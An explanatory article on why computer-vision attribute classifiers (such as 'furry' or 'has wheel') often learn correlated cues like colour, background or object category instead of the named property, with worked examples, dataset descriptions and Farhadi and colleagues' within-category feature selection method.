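# Attribute classifiers that learn correlated cues instead of the named property

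## Visual attributes and the classifiers trained to detect them

In computer vision, a visual attribute is a property that people can name and that objects of different kinds can share, such as "furry", "metallic" or "has wheel". An attribute classifier is a program that estimates whether an image shows one such property. Researchers train the classifier on images that people have labelled as showing or lacking the property. They hope it will then detect the property anywhere, including on kinds of object absent from the training images.

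Many attribute classifiers learned something that accompanied the property in training instead of the property itself. For example, a "wheel" classifier trained on cars and buses might respond to metal. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, described the existing methods as prone to "learning the wrong thing". The *named property* is what people mean by an attribute's name. A *correlated cue* is anything else that accompanies that property in the training images, such as another attribute, the kind of object, a neighbouring part or the background.

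### What researchers wanted attributes for

Object recognition systems in the 2000s mostly learned a fixed list of categories (dog, bus, chair) from labelled photographs and assigned each new picture to one of them. Such a system has no useful output for an object outside its list. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), Farhadi, Endres and colleagues proposed that recognition systems should aim to describe objects instead. A system with attribute classifiers can report "hairy and four-legged" for an animal it cannot name. It can also flag differences between an object and what is usual for its category, such as the lack of a visible wing on an aeroplane. Some of the flags in their experiments were informative mistakes. The system reported a "leaf" on a bird, presumably because the bird was in a tree, and a "horn" on a racing bicycle, because of the handlebars.

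Attributes barely improved object naming across twenty familiar categories. Farhadi and colleagues named 59.4% of objects correctly using predicted attributes and 58.5% using raw image features, and the 59.4% result required a thousand unnamed, automatically generated attributes in addition to the named ones. Attributes helped more when examples were scarce. With attributes, about 40 images per new category worked as well as almost 200 without them.

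Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, pointed out that most categories have no training images, since the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and people have collected and labelled images for very few of them. For example, ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which much of the field relied, had 30 mushroom categories with a thousand images each, according to Feris, Lampert and Parikh (2017), in *Visual Attributes*, while nature has more than ten thousand species of mushroom. People cope with such gaps through descriptions. Someone who has never seen an elephant can pick one out after hearing that elephants are large grey animals with long trunks.

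*Zero-shot recognition* means recognising a category from a list of its attributes, without training images of it. Categories that appear in an attribute classifier's training images are *seen* and all others are *unseen*. Zero-shot recognition depends on classifiers that learn attributes such as "furry" or "has wheel" from seen categories and predict them correctly on unseen ones.

### From an image to an attribute score

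The standard pipeline first turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. Farhadi and colleagues started from a rectangle that someone had already drawn around the object and measured four things inside it:

- colour, by matching each pixel to the nearest of 128 typical colours
- texture, by matching the surroundings of each pixel to the nearest of 256 typical textures
- edges, by sorting the outlines in the picture into eight directions
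- "visual words", by matching small patches to the nearest of 1,000 typical patches, which a computer had found by clustering

The program then counts how often each colour, texture, edge direction and visual word occurs. These counts, called histograms, discard nearly all information about where things are. The program keeps a little of that information by repeating the counts in each of six grid cells over the rectangle, which helps because wheels, for instance, tend to be at the bottom. Together, the counts make 9,751 numbers per object. Colour and texture are meant to capture materials, visual words to capture parts, and edges to capture shape, but every attribute classifier can use all of them.

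Within a few years, features from neural networks displaced these hand-designed counts. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) took OverFeat, an existing network trained on 1.2 million photographs to distinguish 1,000 categories, and fed it images from other tasks. They used the 4,096 activations of one late layer as the features for each image, without training the network further.

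The second step is a linear classifier for each attribute. It multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, so that the score of an image with features $x$ is $w^{T}x$, where $w$ is the list of weights. A high score means "attribute present". Razavian and colleagues found the weights with a support vector machine, a standard method that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(1 - y_i\,w^{T}x_i,\ 0)$$

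Here $y_i$ is $+1$ if training image $i$ is labeled as having the attribute and $-1$ if it is labeled as lacking it. The sum adds a penalty for every training image whose score has the wrong sign, or has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between that term and the sum.

With 64 attributes, a researcher runs this procedure 64 times, each time independently. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) trained their classifiers this way in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, then converted each raw score into a probability, which the next stage needs. Others used logistic regression, a linear method that yields a probability directly.

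Very little in this pipeline was designed for attributes. Gan, Yang and Gong (2016) complained in *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization* that most attribute detectors combined features made for recognising objects with off-the-shelf classifiers. Such features are good at separating zebras from lions and mice, but a "furry" classifier has to group all three together.

### From attributes to a category

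Lampert and colleagues supplied the best-known way of turning attribute predictions into a category, *direct attribute prediction*. Somebody writes down, for each candidate category, which attributes it has. The attribute classifiers run on the new image, and the system picks the category whose list fits their outputs best. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the rule as a score for each category $c$, and the category with the highest score wins:

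$$s_c = \frac{P(a_{c1} \mid x)}{P(a_{c1})} \times \frac{P(a_{c2} \mid x)}{P(a_{c2})} \times \dots \times \frac{P(a_{cM} \mid x)}{P(a_{cM})}$$

The score has one fraction for each of the $M$ attributes. The entry $a_{cm}$ is the "yes" or "no" in the category's list for attribute $m$. The numerator is the probability, according to classifier $m$, that the image matches that entry. The denominator is the share of training categories with the same entry.

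This example uses three unseen animals, three attributes and invented numbers. The picture shows a seal, and the classifiers give "striped" a probability of 0.2, "furry" 0.7 and "has flippers" 0.6. We assume for now that each attribute holds for half of the training categories, so the denominators are the same for every animal and don't affect the comparison. Where an animal's list has "no" for an attribute, the rule uses one minus the probability.

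| Candidate | Striped | Furry | Has flippers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes: 0.2 | yes: 0.7 | no: 0.4 | 0.056 |
| Seal | no: 0.8 | yes: 0.7 | yes: 0.6 | 0.336 |
| Dolphin | no: 0.8 | no: 0.3 | yes: 0.6 | 0.144 |

The seal has the higher product. But if the "furry" classifier fails on wet fur and outputs 0.2, the seal's product drops to 0.096, the dolphin's rises to 0.384, and the system labels the animal a dolphin, even though the other two classifiers' outputs are unchanged.

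The denominators can matter just as much. If the probability for "furry" is again 0.7 but 80% of the training animals are furry, 0.7 is below the base rate and counts as evidence against fur. The seal then scores 1.68 and the dolphin 2.88.

Multiplying also treats every attribute as a separate piece of evidence. If the "furry" and "flippers" classifiers both react to water in the background, the rule counts the water twice.

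The method was attractive because adding a category required only one more row in the table and no training. On ten unseen animals, the 2009 system was right 40.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, according to Gao's (2016) lecture slides on the paper. The slides give 65.9% for ordinary classification, which learns from images of the categories themselves.

Xian and colleagues later reran direct attribute prediction with features from a modern network and got 57.1% accuracy. But the network had been trained on six of the ten "unseen" animals. With ten test animals it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to 44.1%. By then, methods that learn directly how well an image fits a whole attribute list had overtaken direct attribute prediction, and one reached 59.9% on the same stricter test.

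### Four datasets and two kinds of label

Most of the evidence on attribute classifiers comes from four collections of images.

| Dataset | Images | Categories | Attributes | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-Pascal | 12,695 | 20 | 64 | instance-level |
| a-Yahoo | 2,644 | 12 | 64 | instance-level |
| Animals with Attributes | 30,475 | 50 | 85 | class-level |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 11,788 | 200 | 312 | instance-level |

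An annotator gives an *instance-level label* to a single image or object after looking at it. A *class-level label* is given once to a whole category, and the dataset's makers then copy it to all of that category's images.

Farhadi and colleagues built a-Pascal and a-Yahoo as paired datasets. For a-Pascal, they took the people, animals, vehicles and household objects from an existing recognition benchmark and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label each object. The attributes cover shape ("is 3D boxy"), parts ("has snout") and material ("has wood"). The task was not clear-cut, because two workers agreed on 84.1% of labels and the researchers themselves agreed on only 84.3%.

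The twelve a-Yahoo categories do not overlap with the twenty in a-Pascal. The researchers chose them to resemble the a-Pascal categories but combine attributes differently. For example, the wolf resembles the dog, the centaur resembles both people and horses, and the carriage has wheels but is often made of wood. Training on a-Pascal and testing on a-Yahoo therefore shows how well a classifier performs when attributes no longer appear in their usual combinations.

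Lampert and colleagues built the Animals with Attributes dataset around a table from psychology that records how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 animals. The dataset's labels describe each animal in general, and nobody checked them against the photographs, so a photograph showing only a seal's head would still have the label "flippers". The usual split trains on 40 of the animals and tests on the other ten. Because the original images could not be freely redistributed, Xian and colleagues replaced them in 2017 with 37,322 new ones and kept the animals and the attribute table.

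*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of bird photographs. Mechanical Turk workers answered 28 questions about each one. One question is about the colour of the belly and has 15 possible answers. Each possible answer to a question counts as a yes-or-no attribute, which gives 312 attributes in total. Nearly all of them describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. The dataset also marks the positions of 15 parts in each image, so researchers can check which parts of the bird a classifier relies on.

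### Two measures of accuracy

The percentage of correct answers is misleading when an attribute is rare, because a classifier that always outputs "no" will be right on most images. Researchers therefore score how well a classifier ranks the images. The *area under the ROC curve* is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. To compute *average precision*, researchers go down the ranking from the top, calculate at each image with the attribute the share of images so far that have it, and average those shares.

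Farhadi and colleagues chose the area under the curve because it does not depend on how common the attribute is, whereas average precision does. In a set of photographs of people that Razavian and colleagues used, a random classifier has an average precision of 22.0% for "glasses" and 74.7% for "long trousers" because more of the people wear long trousers.

On test objects from categories seen in training, the classifiers of Farhadi and colleagues reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.834 across the 64 attributes. Razavian and colleagues raised this to 0.917 with features from a convolutional network. The same features gave 0.822 when training and test categories differed, so a gap between seen and unseen categories remained.

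### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes this as $f(g(x))$, where the *concept predictor* $g$ maps an image $x$ to concept values and $f$ maps those values to a label. In one of the paper's two applications, the image is a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that value, which updates the prediction. Koh and colleagues count the 2009 animal system of Lampert and colleagues among the early versions of the idea, and the concept predictor corresponds directly to a set of attribute classifiers. The main differences are that $g$ is now a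 deep network that predicts all the concepts together, and that the usual aim is to classify categories seen in training in a way people can inspect. The other application uses the bird dataset. Koh and colleagues found the workers' labels noisy, so they set each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, for example, all crows were given that label. They therefore trained their bird model on 112 class-level concepts, although the dataset has separate labels for each photograph.

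## Why labelled images do not settle which property is learned

Jayaraman and colleagues open their 2014 paper with a puzzle in which the reader has to guess which attribute is present in three pictures and absent from two others. The intended answer is "furry", but "brown", "has ears" and "land-dwelling" fit just as well. Countless unnamed mixtures of colour, texture and shape would also separate the three pictures from the two.

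A person told that an attribute is called "furry" can use the word's meaning to identify the property, but the attribute's name appears nowhere in the classifier's training formula given earlier. Suppose that every furry training image is also brown and every brown one is also furry. The two attributes then have identical labels, so the same procedure run on the same features produces identical weights for both. At least one of the two classifiers is therefore not detecting the property it is named after. Jayaraman and Grauman ask how anyone could learn "furry" and "brown" separately from pictures of furry brown bears alone, which is impossible if the classifiers are trained independently.

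Jayaraman and colleagues describe a linear classifier as a direction in feature space, and point out that standard training can settle on any direction that separates the positive images from the negative ones. There are usually many such directions. If there are at least as many features as training images, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any labelling of those images, even a random one. Farhadi and colleagues were not far from this situation, with 9,751 features for 12,695 objects.

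In a support vector machine, the term that keeps the weights small selects one direction among the many that fit the labelled images. Small weights are enough to separate the positive and negative images using features in which they differ a lot, so those features get most of the weight. If the furry images differ from the others more in their colour counts than in their texture counts, the classifier will rely mainly on colour.

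### A worked example

The bears are an extreme case, because fur and brown always appear together in the images. Real collections nearly always contain some exceptions, but a few furry animals that aren't brown are often not enough to correct the classifier. The following example, with invented numbers, has 100 training images and 100 images of new categories in which fur and brown appear together far less often.

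| | Training images | Images of new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Furry and brown | 45 | 10 |
| Furry, not brown | 5 | 40 |
| Brown, not furry | 5 | 40 |
| Neither | 45 | 10 |

Assume that the program reads colour without error but reads texture correctly only 80% of the time, whatever the colour of the object. The rule "brown means furry" is right on 90 of the 100 training images. A rule that relies on texture, the property we care about, is right on 80. A procedure that has to pick one of these rules will pick colour, even though ten images contradict it.

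A real classifier can use both. To see how it should weigh them, convert each clue into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of being right and wrong. Of the 50 brown training images, 45 are furry, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the natural logarithm is 2.20. The texture reading is right four times for every time it is wrong, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and a logarithm of 1.39. Half of the training images are furry, and errors in reading texture have nothing to do with colour, so the best combination simply adds the two:

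$$\text{score} = 2.20\,c + 1.39\,t$$

Here $c$ is $+1$ for a brown object and $-1$ otherwise, and $t$ is $+1$ if the texture reading is "furry" and $-1$ otherwise. A positive score means "furry". Logistic regression without a weight penalty would learn these weights from enough images in the same proportions.

The two clues conflict in an average of 26 of the 100 training images, and colour is right in 18 of those. When they conflict, the score has the sign of the colour term, because 2.20 is larger than 1.39. So the best combination gives the same yes-or-no answers as colour alone. Texture affects only how the images rank, which changes the area under the ROC curve.

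| Rule | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, new categories | Area under curve, training | Area under curve, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Texture only | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best combination in training | 90% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The combination that looked best in training is wrong four times out of five on the new categories. It is also overconfident. It gives brown objects whose texture looks furry a score of 3.58, which corresponds to a 97% probability of fur, but only half of such objects in the new categories are furry.

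Better texture features would change the result, but collecting ten thousand more photographs in the same proportions would not. If the program read texture correctly 95% of the time, the logarithm for texture would rise to 2.94, the combination would follow texture in every conflict, and it would be right 95% of the time on both sets of images. A different mixture of training images would also work. With counts of 30, 20, 20 and 30, the logarithm for colour falls to 0.41 and texture decides. So the outcome depends on how closely the cue accompanies the named property and how well the features capture the property itself. Labels can contain evidence against "brown means furry" that a classifier with poor texture features cannot use.

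The new categories in this example are deliberately harsh, since brown now indicates that fur is absent. The colour rule would be right half the time if fur and brown were unrelated there, and nobody would notice a problem if they went together as often as in training. The damage a correlated cue does therefore depends on the later categories, which the person training the classifier usually can't inspect. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that $k$ yes-or-no attributes allow up to $2^k$ combinations, and that a training set may contain only a fraction of the plausible ones. The 64 attributes of a-Pascal allow up to $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Most of these are absurd, such as an object with both a snout and a jet engine, but a dataset of 12,695 objects will still miss many sensible ones.

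### Four kinds of correlated cue

The cue in the example is another attribute that occupies the same pixels, so cropping the picture or outlining the animal does not separate fur from brown. Jayaraman and colleagues see this as a reason why attributes are harder to learn cleanly than categories. A pixel normally belongs to one object of interest, but one patch of surface can be brown, round and shiny at once. Closer annotation is also difficult, because people can outline a dog but it is unclear where they should outline "pointiness". The confusion would matter to someone who searches a shop's photographs for pointy-toed shoes and gets black ones because most of the pointy shoes in the training set were black.

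A classifier can also rely on a neighbouring part instead of the named one. Birds with brown wings often have brown heads, and in one of the bird pictures that Jayaraman and colleagues examined, the standard "brown wing" classifier relied on the head. This kind of cue is easier to detect because the two parts are in different places. Since the bird dataset marks the position of each part, a researcher could even restrict the classifier to features from the wing. That works only for attributes that belong to a part, and only in datasets where the parts are marked.

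The background is the most familiar correlated cue. Researchers in object recognition have long known that their systems use it, and have often welcomed this as "context", but it can lead attribute classifiers to the wrong label. New York's Flatiron Building is wedge-shaped, yet the standard classifier in the 2014 experiments labelled it "3D boxy", presumably because most buildings in city scenes are boxes. Drawing a rectangle around the object removes much of the background, but some remains in the corners and between an animal's legs. For Animals with Attributes, Jayaraman and colleagues used the features that came with the dataset, some of which summarise the whole photograph, including any sea, snow or grass in it.

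The fourth cue is the category itself, which has no particular location in the image. Nearly all cars have wheels, so anything that identifies a car, such as the windscreen, the number plate, the overall outline or the road, is evidence for "has wheel". Masking out the background or any single part leaves most of this evidence in place. A system that names objects is supposed to learn such regularities, since a category is more or less a bundle of attributes that occur together, but a system that describes unfamiliar objects needs to detect each attribute separately. Using correlated cues may not always be a mistake, but an attribute classifier that detects cars will be of little use for finding the wheels on a carriage.

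These cues overlap in practice. Blue water behind a whale is part of the background, but it also helps a classifier identify the whale and therefore predict every attribute that whales have.

### When the label belongs to the category

With instance-level labels, the category is an imperfect cue to the attribute. Some cars in a-Pascal have hidden wheels, and the annotators could label those cars accordingly. Class-level labels remove these exceptions because every image in a class gets the same label. In Animals with Attributes, "furry" is in effect a list of animals. Marcus Rohrbach extracted such lists from Wikipedia, web searches and other text instead of asking people, and in one of his diagrams he captioned the attributes "groups of training classes".

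Let $c(x)$ be the category of image $x$. The image's label for attribute $m$ is $a_{c(x)\,m}$, the table entry for that category and attribute, so the label depends only on the image's category. A program that recognises all 40 training animals perfectly and then looks up the answer in the table is therefore a perfect "furry" classifier on those animals. The same method works perfectly for the other 84 attributes and for any other division of the animals into two groups, such as those whose English names come before and after M in the alphabet. There are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, ways to assign "yes" or "no" to 40 animals, and the training procedure handles "furry" exactly as it would handle any of the others.

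A fur detector and a classifier that recognises the animal and looks up in a table whether it is furry both match the labels, so more photographs of the same 40 training animals cannot distinguish them. The dataset has about 600 photographs per animal, but only 40 distinct cases for separating "furry" from "brown", one for each training animal. If no training animal has one property without the other, the labels cannot separate the two.

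A classifier that detects the named property may even score worse than one that recognises the animal. *Learning Image-Specific Attributes by Hyperbolic Neighborhood Graph Propagation* (2019) gives the example of humpback whales, which the class-level table describes as black animals that live in water. Photographed from below, their tails are white, and in some pictures the whale is on the ground. A classifier that correctly finds no black in a picture of a white tail is marked wrong. If one photograph in ten failed to show a property that the table lists for the animal, a flawless detector would be marked wrong on those photographs, while the animal recogniser would match every label. So class-level labels can push training away from the named property, in addition to leaving open which property is learned.

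Annotators can avoid that problem by labelling each image separately. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) reproduces instructions for workers to mark only what they can see directly, leave out hidden attributes that the object may have, and ignore the background. These rules make the labels match the images more closely, but they constrain only what the annotators look at. The classifier still receives the background, the neighbouring parts and everything else that indicates the category. Koh and colleagues instead took a majority vote within each bird species, which made every concept label depend on the species alone.

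Lampert and colleagues built the animal recogniser with a table, as an alternative to direct attribute prediction. In *indirect attribute prediction*, the system learns to recognise the 40 training animals and has no attribute classifiers. Shown a new animal, it estimates how likely the picture is to show each of the 40. For each attribute, it then adds up the probabilities of the animals that the table lists as having it. Suppose a picture of a seal gets 0.5 for otter, 0.3 for walrus and 0.2 for dolphin. If, of these three, the table lists only the otter as furry and only the walrus and dolphin as having flippers, then "furry" and "has flippers" each get 0.5. The system then compares these values with the attribute lists of the unseen animals, much as the direct method does.

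In 2009, Lampert and colleagues named 27.8% of the unseen animals correctly with the indirect method and 40.5% with the direct one, which trains a classifier for each attribute. *Zero-Shot Object Recognition System based on Topic Model* (2014) cites later results of 42.2% for the indirect method and 41.4% for the direct one. These results removed the gap that had suggested the attribute classifiers had learned something beyond resemblance to familiar animals. They do not prove that the classifiers relied on that resemblance, because two systems can reach the same accuracy in different ways. But they do show that, for naming unseen animals, classifiers trained on attributes had no measurable advantage over a system with no attribute classifiers.

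### Attributes that no photograph shows

Animals with Attributes provides a more direct test, though nobody designed it as one. Its attribute table is older than its photographs. According to the dataset's official page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Osherson and four colleagues created the table and published it in a 1991 paper, *Default probability*. They didn't need to limit it to visible attributes, so alongside "stripes" and "hooves" it includes "timid", "smart", "hibernate", "solitary", "smelly" and "plankton", meaning that the animal eats plankton.

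An image classifier cannot detect a smell, so if a "smelly" classifier beats guessing on photographs, it must be using something that accompanies smelliness. The same is true of "eats plankton", except in the rare photograph that shows the animal feeding. A good score on any visible attribute is more ambiguous, because it could come from the named property or from a correlated cue.

Mensink's lecture *Learning using attributes* reproduces the areas under the ROC curve that Lampert and colleagues measured for ten of the attributes on the ten unseen animals.

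| Attribute | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Eats plankton | 0.991 |
| Yellow | 0.929 |
| Has paws | 0.825 |
| Big | 0.797 |
| Lives in trees | 0.788 |
| Blue | 0.782 |
| Smelly | 0.700 |
| Small | 0.694 |
| Brown | 0.621 |
| Has buckteeth | 0.404 |

The highest of the ten scores, 0.991, is for eating plankton. The later attribute classifiers in *Attributes2Classname* (2017) averaged 0.806 over the whole dataset. The ten test animals include the humpback whale, which feeds on tiny crustaceans, and the training animals include other whales. The classifier probably responds to large smooth shapes in open water, which would rank the humpback pictures above nearly all the pictures of leopards, pigs and rats. If the humpback is the only plankton eater among the test animals, as seems likely, the score means that a random humpback picture outranks a random picture of another animal about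 99 times in 100.

This is a problem for the usual check on attribute classifiers, which is to test them on unseen categories. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013), in *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*, justify training the classifiers in advance on the grounds that identifying a property "transcends the specific learning task at hand". The "eats plankton" classifier scores almost perfectly on unseen animals without identifying whether they eat plankton, because the cue it uses carries over from one whale to another. It would presumably fail on a photograph of a whale shark, which also eats plankton, in an aquarium among other large fish that don't. A good score on unseen categories is evidence that a classifier has learned the named property only to the extent that those categories break the correlations in the training set.

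"Smelly" has a lower score, 0.700, but it still scores higher than "brown", which is a visible property. The order of the scores is weak evidence, for two reasons. First, the test labels are also class-level, and a brown animal may look black in shadow or have a white belly turned to the camera, so even a perfect detector of brown would lose points. Second, there are only ten test animals, so one that ranks unusually high or low can change a score a lot. Even with these doubts, "smelly" scores well above 0.5, although the images contain no smell to detect.

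The "has buckteeth" classifier did worse than guessing, ranking pictures of buck-toothed animals below the others more often than above them. In the worked example, the combined rule fell to 0.30 on new categories because brown had changed from a sign of fur to a sign of its absence. The buckteeth classifier may also have relied on a cue that reversed in this way, since teeth are small and rarely visible in a photograph of a whole animal. With so few test animals, the result could also be due to chance.

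## Wheels and metal: feature selection within each category

In 2014, Jayaraman and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to stop classifiers from confusing named attributes that occur together, in the 2009 paper by Farhadi and colleagues that introduced the a-Pascal and a-Yahoo datasets. Farhadi and colleagues give the example of a "wheel" classifier that responds to metal. If its training images show only cars, motorbikes, buses and trains, metal surrounds every wheel. The classifier would still do well on new images of cars and buses, but it would fail on a wooden carriage.

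Farhadi and colleagues did not think this was always harmful, but it causes problems when someone relies on the label "wheel" for an unfamiliar object. They expected these problems to persist because any dataset is small compared with the complexity of the world.

### Comparing predicted with true correlations

The carriage illustrates the argument, but the paper gives no separate score for carriages. Farhadi and colleagues measured the correlation between "wheel" and "metallic", first in the labels and then in the classifiers' predictions. A correlation of 1 means two attributes always occur together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

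The correlation between the "wheel" and "metal" labels is 0.71 in a-Pascal and 0.17 in a-Yahoo. If each attribute applied to half of the objects, the two labels would agree on about 86% of objects in a-Pascal and 59% in a-Yahoo, compared with 50% for unrelated attributes.

Farhadi and colleagues then trained both classifiers on a-Pascal and ran them on a-Yahoo. If both classifiers had been perfect, their predictions would have had a correlation of 0.17. The actual correlation was 0.56, closer to the correlation in a-Pascal than to the one in a-Yahoo.

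Random errors cannot explain this, because they push a correlation towards zero. Suppose each classifier's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the attribute it is named after, and its errors are unrelated to anything else. The correlation between the two sets of predictions would then be $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.17$, or about 0.06. For the correlation to reach 0.56, the classifiers must be responding to something in common.

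The comparison cannot distinguish between a "wheel" classifier that responds to metal, a "metallic" classifier that responds to wheels, and a pair that both respond to vehicles. A lower correlation is not necessarily an improvement, since adding noise to the predictions would also lower it, so the test is useful only alongside some measure of accuracy.

Farhadi and colleagues also subtracted true from predicted correlations for attributes other than wheels and metal, and again found that the classifiers carried over the correlations of the training set.

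### Where in the picture a classifier responds

Each visual word, colour or texture that the program counts comes from a particular place in the image, so Farhadi and colleagues could mark the points whose features raised a classifier's score the most and see whether they lay on the named part. They show the results for "face", "furniture leg" and "skin". Classifiers trained on all 9,751 features tended to rely on features that merely accompany the attribute. In the caption, they warn that training a "hair" classifier this way might produce a skin detector. This is plausible because most visible hair in a-Pascal is on people and close to a face.

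This evidence is weaker than the correlations because it consists of a few pictures that the researchers chose. It also works only for cues located away from the named property, so it cannot distinguish "furry" from "brown".

### How the selection works

Farhadi and colleagues looked for features that predict the attribute among objects of the same category. The usual response to poor generalisation, keeping only the features that also predict well on images held back from training, doesn't help here because the held-back cars are metallic too. For "wheel", their procedure has three steps.

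1. Take the training images of one category, such as cars. Fit a classifier that separates the cars labelled as having a wheel from the cars labelled as having none, using a method that gives most features a weight of exactly zero. Note which features have a non-zero weight. Repeat this for buses, trains and every other category that has examples of both kinds.
2. Pool the noted features, so that a feature stays if at least one category selected it.
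3. Put the images of all categories back together and train a single "wheel" classifier on them, using only the pooled features.

The method in step 1 is L1-regularised logistic regression. For the images of category $c$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i \in c} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\,w^{T}x_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_d |w_d|$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for a car with a wheel and $-1$ for a car without one, and $w_d$ is the weight of feature $d$. The first sum penalises wrong or low-confidence predictions. The second penalises each weight in proportion to its size, scaled by the constant $\lambda$.

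The support vector machine described earlier penalizes the square of each weight. A very small weight adds almost nothing to this penalty, so nearly all features keep one. The L1 penalty rises by the same amount for each equal increase in a weight's size, including the first increase from zero, so a feature that doesn't reduce the errors by more than this amount gets no weight at all.

Step 3 uses only the list of features selected in step 1 and learns new weights for them. Only training requires the category labels, so the finished classifier can run on an object of unknown category, as it must to describe a carriage.

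### Why holding the category fixed helps

In an invented dataset of 100 cars and 100 sheep, every car is metallic and no sheep is. Wheels are visible on 70 of the cars. The program can also detect round outlines, and their presence or absence matches the wheel label for 80% of the cars and 80% of the sheep.

| Rule | Correct on all 200 | Correct on the 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Metallic means wheel | 170 | 70 |
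| Round outline means wheel | 160 | 80 |

Metal looks like the better clue in the mixed collection because it separates cars from sheep. Among the cars, it cannot distinguish those with visible wheels from those without. The metal rule predicts "wheel" for every car and is right only for the 70 whose wheels are visible. A classifier fitted to the cars alone would therefore ignore metal and select the outline. The sheep do not affect the selection, since none of them has a wheel.

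In general, the covariance between a feature $x_d$ and an attribute label $y$, which measures how far they rise and fall together, splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_d, y) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_d, y \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[x_d \mid c],\ E[y \mid c]\big)$$

The covariance between two properties, such as metal and wheels, has two parts. One is the average covariance within a category. The other comes from differences between categories, such as cars having more metal and more wheels than sheep. Ordinary training uses both parts, but the selection step uses only the first, so it discards any cue that is constant within a category, including the category itself and any background that all its pictures share.

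Some of the discarded information can return in step 3, which trains on all categories together. For example, a visual word for a curved, shiny edge might be selected because it helps separate buses with visible wheels from buses without them. It is also more common on vehicles than on animals, and the final classifier can give it a large weight for that reason, since the procedure restricts only which features the classifier can use.

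### What the selection changed

Feature selection reduced the correlation between the "wheel" and "metallic" predictions on a-Yahoo from 0.56 to 0.28, closer to the true value of 0.17. Farhadi and colleagues also compared classifiers trained with and without feature selection on three tasks that depend on a classifier detecting the attribute it is named for.

| Task | All features | Selected features |
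|---|---|---|
| Naming new categories from text descriptions | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Correct reports that a typical attribute is missing | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Correct reports of an unexpected attribute | 24.5% | 47.3% |

In the first task, zero-shot recognition, the system picks the category whose attribute list is closest to its predictions for the image. It was right 32.5% of the time, while guessing among the twelve a-Yahoo categories would be right about 8% of the time. The system did as well as one that learned from the raw features with eight training images per category.

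Naming objects from a written description is a stricter test than ordinary naming, because a description that includes "has wheel" works only if the "wheel" output indicates wheels. When the system had training images of the a-Yahoo categories, it named 69.8% of the objects using the outputs of attribute classifiers trained on a-Pascal. A second classifier that learns from images can use a "wheel" output that really indicates metal, because it learns what that output looks like for carriages.

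The other two tasks, mentioned earlier, are reporting an unusual object's missing attributes and its unexpected ones. Farhadi and colleagues checked these reports by hand. With selected features, about 513 of 752 reports of missing attributes and about 450 of 951 reports of unexpected attributes were correct.

The improvement on missing attributes follows partly from the selection procedure, which chose features that separate cars with wheels from cars without them. A classifier has to make the same distinction to notice that a car has no visible wheel. The percentages also leave out unusual attributes that the system failed to report, so a classifier that reported only the clearest cases could score higher without being better overall. Text descriptions are a more convincing test, because they involve new categories and the system has to choose a category for every image.

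Feature selection also moved the marked points. Farhadi and colleagues could then roughly locate some attributes, such as snouts, rows of windows and chair backs, without having given the classifiers the positions of these parts.

### Seen and unseen categories

Farhadi and colleagues expected no gain from feature selection when the test objects came from the same categories as the training objects. The correlations are then the same, so metal remains as good a clue to wheels as it was in training. Removing that clue can even lower accuracy. In the example with cars and sheep, a classifier forced to use the outline would get 160 of 200 right instead of 170. Scores on familiar categories therefore give no reason to prefer the selected features.

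The researchers tested the classifiers on unseen categories by leaving out one a-Pascal category at a time, and by training on a-Pascal and testing on a-Yahoo. Classifiers for some attributes, such as "engine", "snout" and "furry", generalised well to the left-out categories. Feature selection considerably improved those that did not, including "taillight", "cloth" and "rein". On a-Yahoo, the difficult attributes included "wing", "door" and "headlight", and selection improved those too. It made little difference where the classifiers already generalised well.

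Hays's lecture *Attributes*, which reuses slides by Derek Hoiem, one of the paper's authors, gives an idea of how much accuracy drops on new categories. The average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.794 on a-Pascal to 0.726 on a-Yahoo for parts, from 0.739 to 0.645 for materials, and from 0.739 to 0.677 for shapes. The a-Pascal figures are lower than the paper's average of 0.834, so they probably come from a different run.

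### Where the method breaks down

The selection step needs categories in which some objects have the attribute and others lack it. Class-level labels assign the same value to every object in a category, so Jayaraman and colleagues had to leave the method out of their experiments on Animals with Attributes. The method would not work with Koh and colleagues' majority-vote bird labels either.

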